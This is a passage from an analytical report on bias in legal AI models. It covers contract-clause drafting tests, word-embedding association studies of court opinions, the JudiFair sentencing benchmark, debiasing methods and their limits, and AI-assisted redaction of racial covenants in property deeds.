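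The consumer clauses mainly failed by shifting too much risk onto the consumer, through sweeping disclaimers or a right for the company to change the terms unilaterally. One example was "Provider shall not be liable for any damages under any circumstances." One would expect this from models trained on companies' forms, but the test cannot establish that the training caused it. Narayanan and Singh did not compare the models with human drafters, who also write many such clauses. The prompts targeted known types of failure, so the percentages don't measure how often an ordinary request would produce a faulty clause. Larger models may do better than the ones tested.

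Reviewing a contract may be harder for some models than writing one. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) describes a Japanese legal model that can run on modest hardware. Asked to list the risks to its client in clauses proposed by the other side and suggest changes, the model found only 24% of the points on a checklist drawn from official commentary. It scored 83% when it wrote whole contracts from a list of agreed terms. Its review score was low even though its developers had trained it on sound clauses into which they had inserted one-sided problems, such as unlimited liability for one party. A small business that relied on this model could get a competent draft of its own contract but little warning of the risks in a contract the other side had written.

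Other models have the opposite problem and flag too many acceptable terms. *Harmful Terms and Where to Find Them* (2025) tested whether models could spot unfavorable financial terms on shopping websites. With a detailed description of what to look for, GPT-4o caught 97% of the unfavorable terms but also flagged 34% of the acceptable ones. Extra training cut the older GPT-3.5-Turbo's false alarm rate from 74% to 5.5%, while the share of unfavorable terms it caught fell from 96.5% to 91.5%. So a developer who cares about unfair terms can probably build a decent detector, at least for one narrow kind of contract.

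A model's judgment of a contract clause can depend on how the question is worded. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested five models on 755 clauses from German consumer contracts. GPT-4o called 623 of them void when asked whether each clause was valid or void, but when asked "Is this clause valid?", it answered no for only 472. The same change in wording raised a small Llama model's count of void clauses from 311 to 721. These are 2024 models, and newer ones may be more consistent, but a tenant who asks whether a clause is valid should get the same answer however she phrases the question.

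None of these experiments shows whether a model treats a landlord and a tenant alike. A researcher could test this by asking a model to draft the same lease for the landlord, for the tenant and for both together. A joint draft much closer to the landlord's version would be evidence that the model favors the landlord by default. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) comes close to such a test by having models bargain with each other. Only about 8% of the deals that Claude and GPT-5.4 reached were both efficient and fairly divided, but that figure doesn't show whether the lopsided deals tended to favor one side.

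If shared forms spread harsh terms, they could spread better ones too. Hoffman and Strezhnev's work led to the Philadelphia Fair Lease Project, which, according to Penn Today, promotes a model lease that is fully legal. A landlord could copy that lease as easily as any other form, and a developer could have a chatbot start from it whenever someone in Philadelphia asks for a lease.

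## Measured bias in models of legal language

Researchers have been looking for bias in models of court opinions since about 2019. The earlier studies measured which words appear in similar contexts, and newer ones change a single fact in a case and check whether a model's judgment changes. Researchers have found bias with both methods. Most studies looked at race or gender, though, and few could tell whether a model picked up its bias from legal texts or from the rest of its training data.

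### How an association test works

A word embedding is a list of numbers that stands for a word. A program learns the numbers from the words that appear near it in a corpus, so words from similar contexts, such as "landlord" and "lessor", get similar lists. Real embeddings often have 300 numbers per word. Each list works like an arrow pointing in some direction, and the usual way to compare two words is the cosine similarity of their arrows *a* and *b*:

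cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*b*ₙ) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

Here |*a*| is the length of the arrow *a*, the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Suppose each word has only two numbers. "Granted" is (1, 0), "denied" is (0, 1), "he" is (4, 3) and "she" is (3, 4). The arrow for "he" has a length of 5, so its similarity to "granted" is 4/5, or 0.8, and its similarity to "denied" is 3/5, or 0.6. "He" is therefore more similar to "granted" than to "denied" by 0.2, and "she" is more similar to "denied" by the same amount.

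In 2017 the computer scientist Aylin Caliskan and her colleagues extended this comparison to lists of words in the Word Embedding Association Test. The test averages the leans of each group's words, then divides the difference between the two averages by the standard deviation of all the leans. The result, *d*, runs from −2 to 2, and 0.5 counts as a medium effect. If "he" and "man" lean toward "granted" by 0.2 and 0.1, and "she" and "woman" lean toward "denied" by the same amounts, the averages differ by 0.3, the standard deviation is 0.158 and *d* is 1.9.

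If every lean in this example were a hundredth as large, *d* would still be 1.9. A large *d* means that the two groups of words hardly overlap, but the gap between them can still be small and may not change the outcome of anyone's case.

### Race and gender in American opinions

*Racial bias in legal language* (Rice, Rhodes and Nteta, 2019) applied the test to more than a million opinions from American appeals courts and found African American names closer to unpleasant words and European American names closer to pleasant ones. *Racial Bias Trends in the Text of US Legal Opinions* (Jinturkar and colleagues, 2023) found the same pattern in over 6 million cases from 1860 to 2009, in nearly all regions and periods.

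The results on gender depend more on which words are tested. *Sexism in the Judiciary* (Baker Gillis, 2021) tested 6.7 million decisions from the Caselaw Access Project. With word lists from earlier research, work words such as "salary" and "career" were more closely associated with men, but by only 0.03, less than half a standard deviation for common words in the corpus. When only some of the work words were used, they were more closely associated with women.

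Baker Gillis then used a program to find the 500 words whose use differed most between sentences about men and sentences about women. Leaving aside pronouns and legal terms, the most male word was "office" and the most female was "husband". None of the 250 most female words was about employment, and none of the 250 most male words was about family. When the test used work words from this list, the lean toward men grew to 0.19. That test is partly circular, since words chosen for their gender skew will show a gender skew. The list itself still suggests that American case law has mostly described men as workers and women as wives and mothers.

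The association between work words and men weakened over the last century and was close to zero after 1980. It weakened as women's employment grew, and employment statistically accounts for 88% of the variation (R² = 0.88). But almost any two things that changed steadily over a century would correlate, so this is weak evidence that one caused the other.

### Why general tests misfire on legal text

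Caliskan's test uses first names to stand for groups, which suits news and web pages. Matthews, Hudzina and Sepehr (2022) point out in *Gender and Racial Stereotype Detection in Legal Opinion Word Embeddings* that judges tend to give a person's full name once and then write "Mr. Bostock" or "he". A test of first names misses what the opinion says about the person after that. It can also pick up the names of judges, because opinions usually identify them by full name and title, and most judges have been men.

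The standard lists of pleasant and unpleasant words are also poorly suited to legal texts. The unpleasant list includes "divorce", "accident" and "jail", any of which may simply be what a case is about. When judges criticize something, they are more likely to call it "meritless" or "erroneous" than "ugly".

Matthews and colleagues adapted the test to legal text and ran it on over 12 million American legal opinions. They used surnames that belong to one racial group at least 90% of the time, and gendered words such as "man" and "she". They replaced the pleasant and unpleasant words with terms of legal approval and criticism, and added a test with words for winning and losing a motion, such as "granted" and "denied".

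The general and legal tests often gave conflicting results. Female words were slightly closer to pleasant words than male words were (*d* = 0.20), but male words were closer to words for winning (*d* = 0.46). Asian and Pacific Islander surnames scored well on pleasantness but badly on legal approval. A developer who ran only the general test might conclude that the embeddings favored women and Asian and Pacific Islander people.

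The legal test has its own flaw: it lists "affirmed" as a winning word and "vacated" as a losing word. When a prisoner appeals her conviction, the court rules against her by affirming it and for her by vacating it. The scores for any group that often appears in such appeals are therefore hard to interpret.

Matthews and colleagues tested whether the bias came from old opinions by retraining the embeddings on opinions since 1865 and then on progressively more recent sets, the last of which began in 2000. In every set, Black and Hispanic surnames had moderate to large negative scores compared with European ones. The gap in legal approval shrank slightly as older opinions dropped out, but the gap in winning and losing stayed about the same. Excluding historical opinions would therefore remove much of the legal knowledge available to a model but little of this bias.

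Matthews and colleagues also found that the link between men and careers persisted in the newest opinions. The apparent conflict with Baker Gillis may arise because Matthews and colleagues compared career words with family words, while Baker Gillis looked at work words alone. Matthews and colleagues' effect size, *d*, can also stay high while the underlying gap shrinks.

### Do judges who write this way act differently?

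In *Gender Attitudes in the Judiciary*, Ash, Chen and Ornaghi (2024) tested whether stereotyped language in judges' opinions is related to how the judges behave. They trained separate embeddings on the opinions of each of 139 federal appeals judges. They then measured each judge's "gender slant" as the cosine similarity between the direction from female words to male words and the direction from family words to career words. Gender slant is high if a judge's language associates men with careers and women with families. Women and younger judges had less of it, and having a daughter reduced it.

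Within each court and year, judges get their cases more or less at random, so judges with a high slant get the same kinds of cases as other judges. In disputes about gender, a judge whose slant was one standard deviation higher was 4.1 percentage points more likely to vote against expanding women's rights. Such judges were also 1 percentage point more likely to reverse a female trial judge, compared with a male one, and 1.7 points less likely to pick a woman when they chose who would write the court's opinion. They also cited fewer opinions by women, though this result is less reliable.

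Slant was not randomly assigned to judges, so other differences between them could explain some of these results. Ash and colleagues controlled for the judges' sex and ideology, among other things. Slant also had little or no effect on how judges treated colleagues from racial minorities or colleagues appointed by Democratic presidents, which suggests that it measures attitudes to gender. If so, the wording of opinions reflects attitudes that also affected who won. A language model could learn from both the wording and the outcomes, but this study did not test whether any model does.

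### Switzerland, India and Kenya

Wehnert, Ertas and De Luca (2024), in *Analyzing Bias in Swiss Federal Supreme Court Judgments*, looked for words describing people that were associated with winning or losing a case. Their dataset has 85,274 cases in German, French and Italian. They took 70 terms that experts had marked as undesirable ways to describe people, translated them by machine and counted how often each appeared in dismissed and successful cases. The French "victime" (victim) appeared 3,928 times, and 79.7% of these mentions were in dismissed cases, compared with a dismissal rate of 76.2% across all cases. The German "Hausfrau" (housewife) was associated with success, with 43.8% of its mentions in successful cases, compared with a success rate of 23.8% across all cases.

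I doubt these differences reveal much about bias. The Italian word for housewife leaned toward dismissal, and the word for "Arab" or "Arabic" leaned in opposite directions in French and German. Some of the translated terms, such as "berechtigt" (entitled), are ordinary legal vocabulary. "Hausfrau" may also mark a kind of dispute that people often win, regardless of what the judges think of housewives. Wehnert and colleagues' most accurate model for predicting outcomes was right 81% of the time, about as often as if it had always predicted dismissal.

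Wehnert and colleagues also cite a study of millions of Indian criminal cases, which found that judges, on average, showed almost no favoritism toward defendants who shared their gender or religion. However, *Ethnic Bias in Judicial Decision Making* found that judges in Kenya were 3 to 5 percentage points more likely to grant criminal appeals from members of their own ethnic group. Bias in one country's judgments is therefore poor evidence of bias in another's.

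### JudiFair

A counterfactual test changes one fact that should not matter and checks whether the model's answer changes. This finds bias more directly than measuring associations between words, because it examines the model's decisions. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) built JudiFair, a dataset for such tests. *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (2026), a survey, describes JudiFair as the first large-scale benchmark of judicial fairness in language models, but notes that it covers only Chinese law.

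Hu and colleagues took 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and chose 65 attributes that should not affect a sentence, with 161 possible values between them. Pairing each judgment with each value gives 177,100 versions of the cases. For example, the same defendant has no savings in one version and a million yuan in another. Twenty-five of the attributes concern the crime, the defendant or the victim, and the other 40 concern procedure, including who the lawyer, prosecutor and judge are. They left out cases where the law makes an attribute relevant, as it does with a defendant's occupation in a bribery case.

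They told each of 16 models to act as a judge and give a sentence in months, without any explanation. To measure the effect of each attribute, they used a regression, which in simplified form is

ln(*sentence* + 1) = *γ* + *α* × *changed* + *case* + *error*

where *changed* is 1 if the case contains the altered fact and 0 if it does not, and *γ* is a constant. The term *case* is a separate constant for each of the original judgments, which means that the regression compares each case only with other versions of itself. The effect of the altered fact is *α*. A value of −0.055, for instance, means that sentences were about 5% shorter, or roughly three months less on a sentence of five years.

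The table gives some of the statistically significant effects. The numbers of models are minimums.

| Change to the case | Shorter sentences | Longer sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Defendant has no savings instead of a million yuan | 8 models, by 2–12% | 1 model, by 8% |
| Victim has no savings instead of a million yuan | 6 models, by 2–8% | 1 model, by 7% |
| Defendant is female instead of male | 3 models, by 3–4% | 6 models, by 4–11% |
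| Defendant is from an ethnic minority instead of Han Chinese | 6 models, by 6–13% | 2 models, by 2–4% |
| Case is in a high court instead of a primary court | None | 10 models, by 2–10% |

Wealth was among the attributes that most often affected the models' output. Most of the affected models were more lenient to poor defendants, perhaps because they treated poverty as a mitigating factor. More worryingly, they also tended to give shorter sentences when the victim was poor.

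Hu and colleagues write that the models' biases tend to mirror those of human judges, for example by generally treating female defendants more leniently. Their results don't support this example, because more models gave women longer sentences than gave them shorter ones.

Hu and colleagues made 96 comparisons per model, so about ten should pass their loosest significance threshold by chance even if a model has no bias. With the models' randomness setting at zero, they counted between 12 and 39 biased values per model. For 14 of the 15 models tested this way, the count was too high for chance to be a plausible explanation.

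Hu and colleagues also checked whether a model's errors were larger for some groups than for others, which is different from bias. If a man and a woman are each sentenced to 150 months, and a model predicts 100 for him and 200 for her, the model is biased but equally wrong about both. Fourteen of the 15 models had significantly larger errors for some groups.

### Did more accurate models have more bias?

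Hu and colleagues found that the models whose predicted sentences were closest to the real ones showed bias on more attributes. Their explanation is that a model gets better at predicting judges' decisions partly by learning judges' biases. Earlier research had found, for example, that Chinese courts punish people with rural household registration more harshly. A model that ignores registration would predict slightly short sentences for these defendants, and learning the bias would correct this error. If this explanation is right, developers could not judge a legal model by its accuracy alone, because some of it would come from copying unfair decisions.

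The explanation is plausible, but much of the evidence for it comes from one model. LFM 40B had the largest average error, 111 months, and the fewest biased attributes. It also changed its sentence in 59% of cases when an attribute changed, and such erratic answers make even a large bias harder to detect statistically. Across all 15 models, the correlation between average error and the number of biased attributes is −0.70. Without LFM 40B, it weakens to −0.42, which is not statistically significant with only 14 models.

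A better test would use more accurate models and compare the size of the biases instead of counting how many were detectable. The sentences the models predicted were off by more than five years on average, so even the "accurate" models predicted judges' decisions poorly. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and most are small.

### What newer tests have found

The 2026 studies add evidence on related questions but don't repeat JudiFair's whole set of attributes on newer models. *Judge AI* (2026) compared GPT with human judges and law students in an appeal against a criminal conviction, varying whether precedent favored the defendant and whether the defendant was sympathetic. GPT followed precedent more consistently than the judges did, including when precedent required a ruling for an unsympathetic defendant. This consistency benefits people whom judges dislike, but it also means the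 model will more strictly follow a precedent that an insurer obtained by choosing which cases to fight.

The choice of model also matters. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) had 20 models play jurors with different backgrounds in 500 invented criminal cases, with and without a statement from the defendant. The cases were meant to be difficult. On average, the most common verdict in a case got 64.5% of the votes, and only three cases had unanimous votes.

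Some models are biased toward conviction. *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) tested a system based on Qwen 2.5, a 2024 model, on Chinese criminal cases. The system convicted 38.8% of the defendants who should have gone free. Adding a second AI agent to argue for the defense lowered this to 23.2%, but raised the share of guilty defendants who went free from 2.0% to 21.6%. The original bias may come from Chinese court records, which contain very few acquittals, although the experiment did not test this.

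### Learned from law or from everything else?

None of these results proves that a model learned its bias from legal texts. Large language models are also trained on news, fiction and online arguments, which contain many of the same stereotypes, so a model could learn them without any court opinions. When Matthews and colleagues ran Caliskan's original tests on court opinions, the link between men and careers was about as strong as in web text (*d* = 1.75 in the opinions and 1.81 in web text). The racial gap in pleasantness was smaller in the opinions (0.88, compared with 1.41). In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) had found that embeddings trained on news and on web pages linked jobs to men or women in similar ways, with a correlation of 0.81.

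Models also show bias when judging non-legal disputes. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) used posts in which people describe a quarrel and ask who was in the wrong. When changing someone's gender changed the model's verdict, the change usually favored the woman. Most of the affected models in JudiFair did the opposite with female defendants, though the two studies mostly tested different models.

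The way a person writes may also affect the answers they get. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, took real conversations between people and chatbots and added a factual question to the end of each, for example about the user's legal rights. Two models' answers varied with the user's ethnicity and gender, which the models could only have inferred from the conversation. The models were already unsure about the legal questions, so the effect is probably smaller for ordinary questions. The conversations also differed in topic as well as style. But if the effect is real, two tenants with identical rights could get different answers because of how they write.

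JudiFair contains a better clue to where the biases come from. Ten models gave longer sentences when the case was in a high court. They could have learned this from judgments, because higher courts handle more serious crimes. But at least six models also gave longer sentences, by up to 12%, when the *judge* had no savings, while LFM 7B gave sentences 40% shorter. Chinese judgments don't mention judges' savings, so the models cannot have learned a direct link between savings and sentences from them. They may have applied general ideas about rich and poor people, or reacted unpredictably to a strange fact.

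To separate the sources of bias, researchers could train the same small model twice, once on general text plus a legal corpus and once on the same general text plus an equal amount of extra news. They would then run the same counterfactual tests on both versions. If changing a defendant's surname adds 8% to the predicted sentence in the model with the legal corpus and 3% in the model with extra news, the legal corpus accounts for about five percentage points of the increase. The researchers would have to repeat each training run from different random starting weights, because a bias of this size could also appear by chance.

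Researchers could then train a version on the same legal corpus with surnames swapped at random between cases. This would break any link between surnames and outcomes while leaving the rules, style and outcomes intact. If the extra five points disappeared, the model must have learned them from that link. If they remained, something else about legal text would be responsible, such as its tendency to make the model harsher to people it already treated badly.

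A test that requires less training would use existing models, such as the original BERT and the version with extra training on American court decisions. But extra training on any text could change a model's biases, so the comparison would also need a version with equally long extra training on non-legal text. Outsiders can't run such experiments on the leading chatbots because their training data is secret, and results from small models may not carry over to them.

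### The missing tests of economic power

The studies of word embeddings tested race and gender but not wealth, partly for practical reasons. Surnames and pronouns are easy to find in an opinion, but a party's income usually isn't stated. The choice probably also follows discrimination law, which in many countries forbids unequal treatment by race or sex but not by wealth. Matthews and colleagues filtered their list of surnames to remove those that often refer to a company or a place. This was sensible in a study of race, but it also removed some of the most powerful parties in the corpus.

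Hu and colleagues tested the effects of the defendant's wealth and of having a private or court-appointed lawyer. In most models, the type of lawyer made no detectable difference. GLM 4 gave sentences about 2% shorter to defendants with an appointed lawyer, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. But the test changed only one sentence of text, about how the defendant got the lawyer, so it could not capture what a good lawyer does, such as finding a witness or noticing that the police broke the rules. JudiFair also has no version in which the defendant has no lawyer, and none in which a party is a company.

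One other study, *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026), comes close to testing status. It examined whether prestige affects models' sentencing decisions and whether models rate people as more virtuous for having been wronged. It found that models were modestly less biased than humans on some biases but had a stronger tendency to rate victims as virtuous. Results varied too much between models and runs for the study to recommend using the models in court.

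Better experiments are possible. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a setup in which AI advocates write arguments for both sides and another model decides who should win. To measure how much a model's decisions depend on the quality of a party's lawyer, researchers could give one side a much weaker advocate, then switch the two and see how often the result changes. They could also rewrite a debt case so that the creditor is a bank in one version and a neighbor in another, as long as the law treats both creditors the same.

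Even a model that passed all these tests could favor the stronger side. A counterfactual test keeps the rule and the facts of the case fixed, but parties with economic power often use it to change them. For example, a model that applies an insurer's harsh rule about late notice will turn down a customer who gave notice late because she was in the hospital, whatever her race or wealth. Swapping those attributes will not reveal that the rule favors the insurer.

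To detect this, researchers would need to know which claims were strong before the parties settled them. Experts have already judged the strength of claims in the malpractice research that Klerman and Lee reviewed. A researcher could give a model the same claims, including the settled ones, and check whether it tells patients with strong claims that they have a case.

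## Debiasing methods and what they can remove

Debiasing means altering a model's data, training or outputs to reduce an unwanted association or difference in treatment. A developer can filter legal texts before training, adjust the numbers that represent words, or change how the model learns from its errors. Governments can also correct the legal documents themselves. The clearest success so far is a project that found racist clauses in old property deeds. It helped that American law had already declared those clauses illegal. Corrections inside models have worked less well.

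### Filtering legal texts

Toxicity filters, which estimate the probability that a sentence is hateful or insulting, are one way to keep prejudice out of the training data. Henderson and colleagues, who compiled Pile of Law, tried four such filters on sentences from US Supreme Court opinions.

| Opinion | What the sentence does | Scores from the four filters |
|---|---|---|
| *Loving v. Virginia* (1967) | Quotes a ban on interracial marriage, which the court then struck down | 0.52, 0.54, 0.60, 0.94 |
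| *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857) | Denies that free Black people are citizens | 0.29, 0.50, 0.26, 0.54 |
| *Hunter v. Erickson* (1969) | Remarks that laws against discrimination are not needed to protect the majority | 0.02, 0.05, 0.00, 0.81 |

A developer who dropped every sentence scoring above 0.5 would lose the *Loving* sentence with any of the four filters. The *Dred Scott* sentence clearly exceeds that threshold with only one of them, perhaps because its language is archaic. The share of sentences that the filters flag in civil rights cases also jumps between 1950 and 1970, when the court was probably quoting many racist laws in order to strike them down.

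Context can also make a filter miss abuse. When Henderson and colleagues took 5,000 highly toxic sentences and added the two sentences before and after each, their toxicity scores fell by about 56 percentage points, though some of the passages were still plainly offensive.

A filter could instead learn its rules from what courts do. The US Board of Immigration Appeals publishes some decisions with the applicant's full name and others with initials. Henderson and colleagues hid the names and trained a small model to predict from a paragraph which form the board had used. The model's F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most true cases and raises few false alarms, was about 80%. Adding a sentence about asylum or torture to unrelated biographies made the model more likely to recommend initials, and adding one about a criminal offense made it less likely. Both effects are largely consistent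 with federal regulations.

This approach would be harder to use against prejudice, because courts do not mark their own prejudiced sentences. Professional rules forbid judges and lawyers to use slurs but tolerate stereotypes in polite language. Henderson and colleagues could not measure how common such stereotypes are in Pile of Law. A filter that learned from these rules would keep an opinion in which the judge called a woman's testimony "unconvincing" but actually dismissed it because of her sex.

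Henderson and colleagues left the opinions in Pile of Law largely unfiltered. They argue that legal models must understand cases such as *Loving* and *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 decision against segregated schools, and explaining either case requires describing the unjust law it ended. Even deleting names does damage, because a reader who sees "In *Brown*, Justice Warren wrote" with both names blanked out can't tell which precedent it is about. Leaving out all older opinions is even cruder, and Matthews and colleagues found that it barely changed the racial gap in words for winning and losing.

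### Subtracting gender from word embeddings

Developers can leave the texts alone and correct the word embeddings. If *v* is the list of numbers for a word and *g* is an arrow of length 1 that points from male words to female ones, the corrected list is

*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *g*)*g*

The product *v* · *g* measures how far the word leans along the gender direction, and the formula subtracts exactly that much.

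If "he" is (4, 3) and "she" is (3, 4), the difference between them is (−1, 1), and dividing it by its length gives *g* = (−0.71, 0.71). If "granted" is (1, 0), its lean is −0.71, toward "he". Subtracting −0.71 times *g* turns it into (0.5, 0.5), which is equally similar to "he" and "she". If "denied" is (0, 1), its lean is 0.71, toward "she", and the formula also turns it into (0.5, 0.5).

The gender lean is gone, but "granted" and "denied" now have the same vector. This is an extreme case, because the example has only two dimensions and the words differed only along the gender direction. In a 300-dimensional embedding, words can differ along many other directions, but debiasing still removes any legal meaning that lies along the gender direction.

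Sevim, Şahinuç and Koç (2022), in *Gender bias in legal corpora and debiasing it*, applied this correction to embeddings trained mostly on British, European and other legislation. They used a version by Bolukbasi and colleagues that finds the gender direction from ten pairs of words and doesn't change words that are gendered by definition, such as "mother". To measure bias, they listed 57 words connected with crime. In an existing set of legal embeddings, "burglary" had the largest lean, 0.23 towards male on a scale where 1 is the maximum. In the embeddings they trained on 327,248 documents, the largest lean was 0.15, for "disregard". After the correction, no word on the list leaned either way by more than about 0.00000003.

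That number is less impressive than it looks, because the formula subtracts the same quantity the test measures. Sevim and colleagues also report that the corrected embeddings still worked for labeling parts of speech and predicting decisions of the European Court of Human Rights.

A debiasing method can appear to work and still leave most of the bias in place. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) examined two debiasing methods for embeddings and concluded that they mostly hide gender bias. Gonen and Goldberg could still recover the bias from the distances between supposedly neutral words.

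For example, suppose the first number for each word is its gender lean and the second reflects how often the word appears in passages about the home.

| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| salary | (−0.6, −0.8) | (0, −0.8) |
| office | (−0.5, −0.7) | (0, −0.7) |
| childcare | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0.8) |
| housework | (0.5, 0.7) | (0, 0.7) |

All four words now have a gender lean of zero. But "childcare" is still close to "housework" and far from "salary", so a program that sorts the words into two groups by distance will still separate the formerly male words from the formerly female ones. A model of wage claims that has learned to predict low awards for women could still predict them whenever a file mentions childcare.

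### Changing how a model learns

Newer language models give a word different numbers in each sentence, so there is no single set of numbers per word to correct. *Measuring and mitigating gender bias in legal contextualized language models* instead proposes fine-tuning BERT-based legal models on texts from the European Court of Human Rights. Its bias test combines sentence templates with crime words from an FBI database.

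Texts about human rights are not necessarily balanced. *FairLex* (Chalkidis, Pasini and colleagues, 2022) used about 9,000 European Court of Human Rights cases as training data, and nearly three-quarters of the applicants whose sex could be identified were men. A test with templates measures what a model associates with crime words, so a model could improve on it without treating the people in real cases any differently.

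FairLex tests this more directly by comparing a model's accuracy, measured by F1 score, across groups such as men and women or speakers of different languages. Chalkidis and colleagues call a model fair if its scores are similar for every group. FairLex covers cases from the European Court of Human Rights, the US Supreme Court, the Swiss Federal Supreme Court and Chinese criminal courts. The model predicts the court's decision in most of these, but only the topic of the case for the US Supreme Court.

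Several methods for closing the gaps between groups were compared with ordinary training. One, Group DRO, gives more weight to whichever groups the model currently does worst on. It multiplies each group's weight by *e* to the power of the group's average error, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. If two groups start with equal weights and have errors of 1 and 2, their new weights are about 27% and 73%, so training concentrates on the second group.

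The table compares ordinary training with Group DRO. The gap is the standard deviation of the groups' scores.

| Court and groups | Average score | Gap | Weakest group's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss court, by language | 67.8 → 70.5 | 2.1 → 0.6 | 65.0 → 69.9 |
| Human rights court, by region of the accused state | 53.2 → 55.0 | 8.3 → 5.2 | 44.9 → 49.8 |
| Human rights court, by applicant's sex | 57.5 → 56.3 | 3.1 → 1.9 | 54.4 → 55.0 |
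| Swiss court, by region | 69.7 → 67.7 | 2.9 → 4.2 | 63.9 → 60.2 |
| Swiss court, by area of law | 69.4 → 57.5 | 9.6 → 5.6 | 56.9 → 52.6 |

For the Swiss languages, Group DRO worked as intended and also raised the average score. For areas of law, it narrowed the gap but lowered every group's score. The weakest group lost more than four points, and the others lost even more. Anyone who measured only the gap would mistake this for progress. Across all ten attributes in FairLex, Group DRO raised the weakest group's score on four and lowered it on six, and no other method was consistently better.

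Another method, adversarial removal, trains a second network to predict a case's group from the main model's internal numbers and penalizes the main model when the prediction is right. Chalkidis and colleagues used it on Supreme Court cases to hide whether the respondent was a person, a public body, an organization or a facility. The average score fell from 75.1 to 56.9, and the gap between the groups grew. One likely reason is that the kind of party helps reveal the topic, since criminal procedure cases are usually about people and economic regulation cases are often about companies.

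The correct answers in FairLex are the courts' own rulings, except in the Supreme Court data. If a court is harsher to women, a model that predicts its rulings equally well for both sexes is fair by this definition, even if it predicts harsher outcomes for women.

*SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) tried a correction that doesn't name any group. The correction builds on a psychological theory that people stereotype others mainly by how warm and competent they seem. The researchers trained a legal version of BERT to predict which human rights an applicant said a state had violated. During training, they added a penalty that pushed apart the model's numbers for 38 pairs of opposites related to warmth and competence.

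The researchers repeated the experiment with five random starting points. With the penalty, the average F1 score went from 0.670 to 0.656, a difference small enough to be chance. The penalty didn't make the model fairer. The average gap between ethnic groups in how often the model predicted a given violation went from 0.119 to 0.117, and the gap for gender went from 0.149 to 0.156. The researchers had decided in advance to count only a drop of at least 0.05 as meaningful. A control with ordinary word pairs such as "man" and "woman" did not reduce the gender gap either.

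The groups in this study are rough because El Kacemi and colleagues sorted cases by keyword. Of the 1,000 test cases, 931 contained a gender keyword, which left only 69 for comparison. Equal rates of prediction may also be the wrong goal. If asylum seekers complain of ill-treatment more often than other applicants do, an accurate model should predict that complaint more often for them. But a second measure that takes the true answers into account showed no consistent improvement either. El Kacemi and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which Brandl and others tried five fairness methods on cases from the same court and found no reliable gain.

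The penalty's one clear effect was harmful, because it made explanations of the model's predictions less reliable. El Kacemi and colleagues used software that picks out the words that most influenced each prediction. If those words really explain the prediction, the model should give nearly the same answer when given only those words. With only the top 10% of words, the predicted probability changed by an average of 13 percentage points for the ordinary model and 18 for the debiased one. Random pairs of words did similar damage, so the theory of stereotypes was not responsible. Such explanations would therefore be less useful to a lawyer checking the debiased model for prejudice.

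### Correcting the documents

A 1940 deed in Santa Clara County, California, barred everyone who was not white from living on the property, "except as servants of residents". The Supreme Court made such racial covenants unenforceable in 1948, and Congress outlawed them in 1968, but the words stayed in the records. Since 2021, California law has required every county to find and redact these covenants. Santa Clara County has 84 million pages of property records, which would take one person about 160 years to read.

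In *AI for Scaling Legal Reform*, Surani, Suzgun and colleagues (2025) describe a faster way to find racial covenants in property deeds, which they developed with the county. They fine-tuned a small open model, Mistral 7B, on about 3,000 labeled pages and ran it on 5.2 million pages of older records. The run took six days and cost $258, compared with an estimated $1.4 million and nearly ten years for one staff member to review the pages by hand. They found about 7,500 deeds with racial covenants and estimate that such covenants applied to a quarter of the county's properties in 1950.

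On 739 test pages, the model found 99.4% of the covenants and wrongly flagged no pages. A keyword search wrongly flagged 28.9% of the pages without a covenant, partly because misread scans produced false matches. The model may find a smaller share of the covenants in the county's records as a whole, because the researchers chose many of the labeled pages by searching for obvious racial terms, and it could do worse on covenants with unusual wording.

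The model also flagged fair-housing clauses in some 1970s deeds as racial covenants, although these clauses forbid owners to discriminate by race. Toxicity filters made a similar mistake with *Loving*. The problem did not show up in testing because the test pages from the county all dated from before the 1940s. Surani and colleagues then discarded flags with low confidence and any passage containing the words "fair housing". In a random sample of 200 of the remaining flags, two were wrong.

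A county lawyer, not software, must give final approval to each redaction, and the county must keep the original page. Lawyers had confirmed more than 4,500 of the covenants when Surani and colleagues published their results.

Redacting a racial covenant can spare a buyer from finding an insult in the deed to her home. It doesn't change her rights, because courts have been unable to enforce the covenant since 1948, and it doesn't compensate the families who could not buy there. For training a model, the original page with a note about its legal status is more useful than the redacted one, much as flagging a slave case is more useful than deleting it. If a homeowner asks a chatbot whether a covenant in an old deed binds her, it can answer well only if its training included both the covenants and the decision that made them unenforceable.

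### When debiasing makes legal advice wrong

Suppose that in 2024 a developer thought California's five-day deadline for answering an eviction suit was unfair, and so trained a chatbot on texts that gave tenants the 30 days most other defendants had. A tenant asks how long she has, and the chatbot tells her 30 days. She files her answer on the twelfth day and learns that the landlord has already won by default. The landlord's lawyer had checked the statute, so the false deadline hurt only the tenant, whom the developer wanted to help.

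Some corrections can make a chatbot both fairer and more accurate. If it gives two tenants different deadlines because of their surnames, at least one answer is wrong, and removing the difference can fix the error. Fairness and accuracy conflict when a correction changes the answer to a question about what the law is.

A developer can cause such a change unintentionally. In some economies, widows and widowers have unequal inheritance rights. The correction that Sevim and colleagues used leaves words that are gendered by definition unchanged, but only if someone has listed them. If "widow" isn't on the list, the formula moves it closer to "widower", and a model that uses these embeddings has less information for working out what each inherits. Adversarial removal is riskier here because its purpose is to stop the model from encoding a person's sex, and in those economies the right answer depends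 on that person's sex.

The conflict is weaker where the written law is more favorable to tenants than common practice is. A tenant whose lease contains a void clause, such as one that frees the landlord from liability for negligence, needs a model that describes the law accurately rather than repeating what most leases contain.

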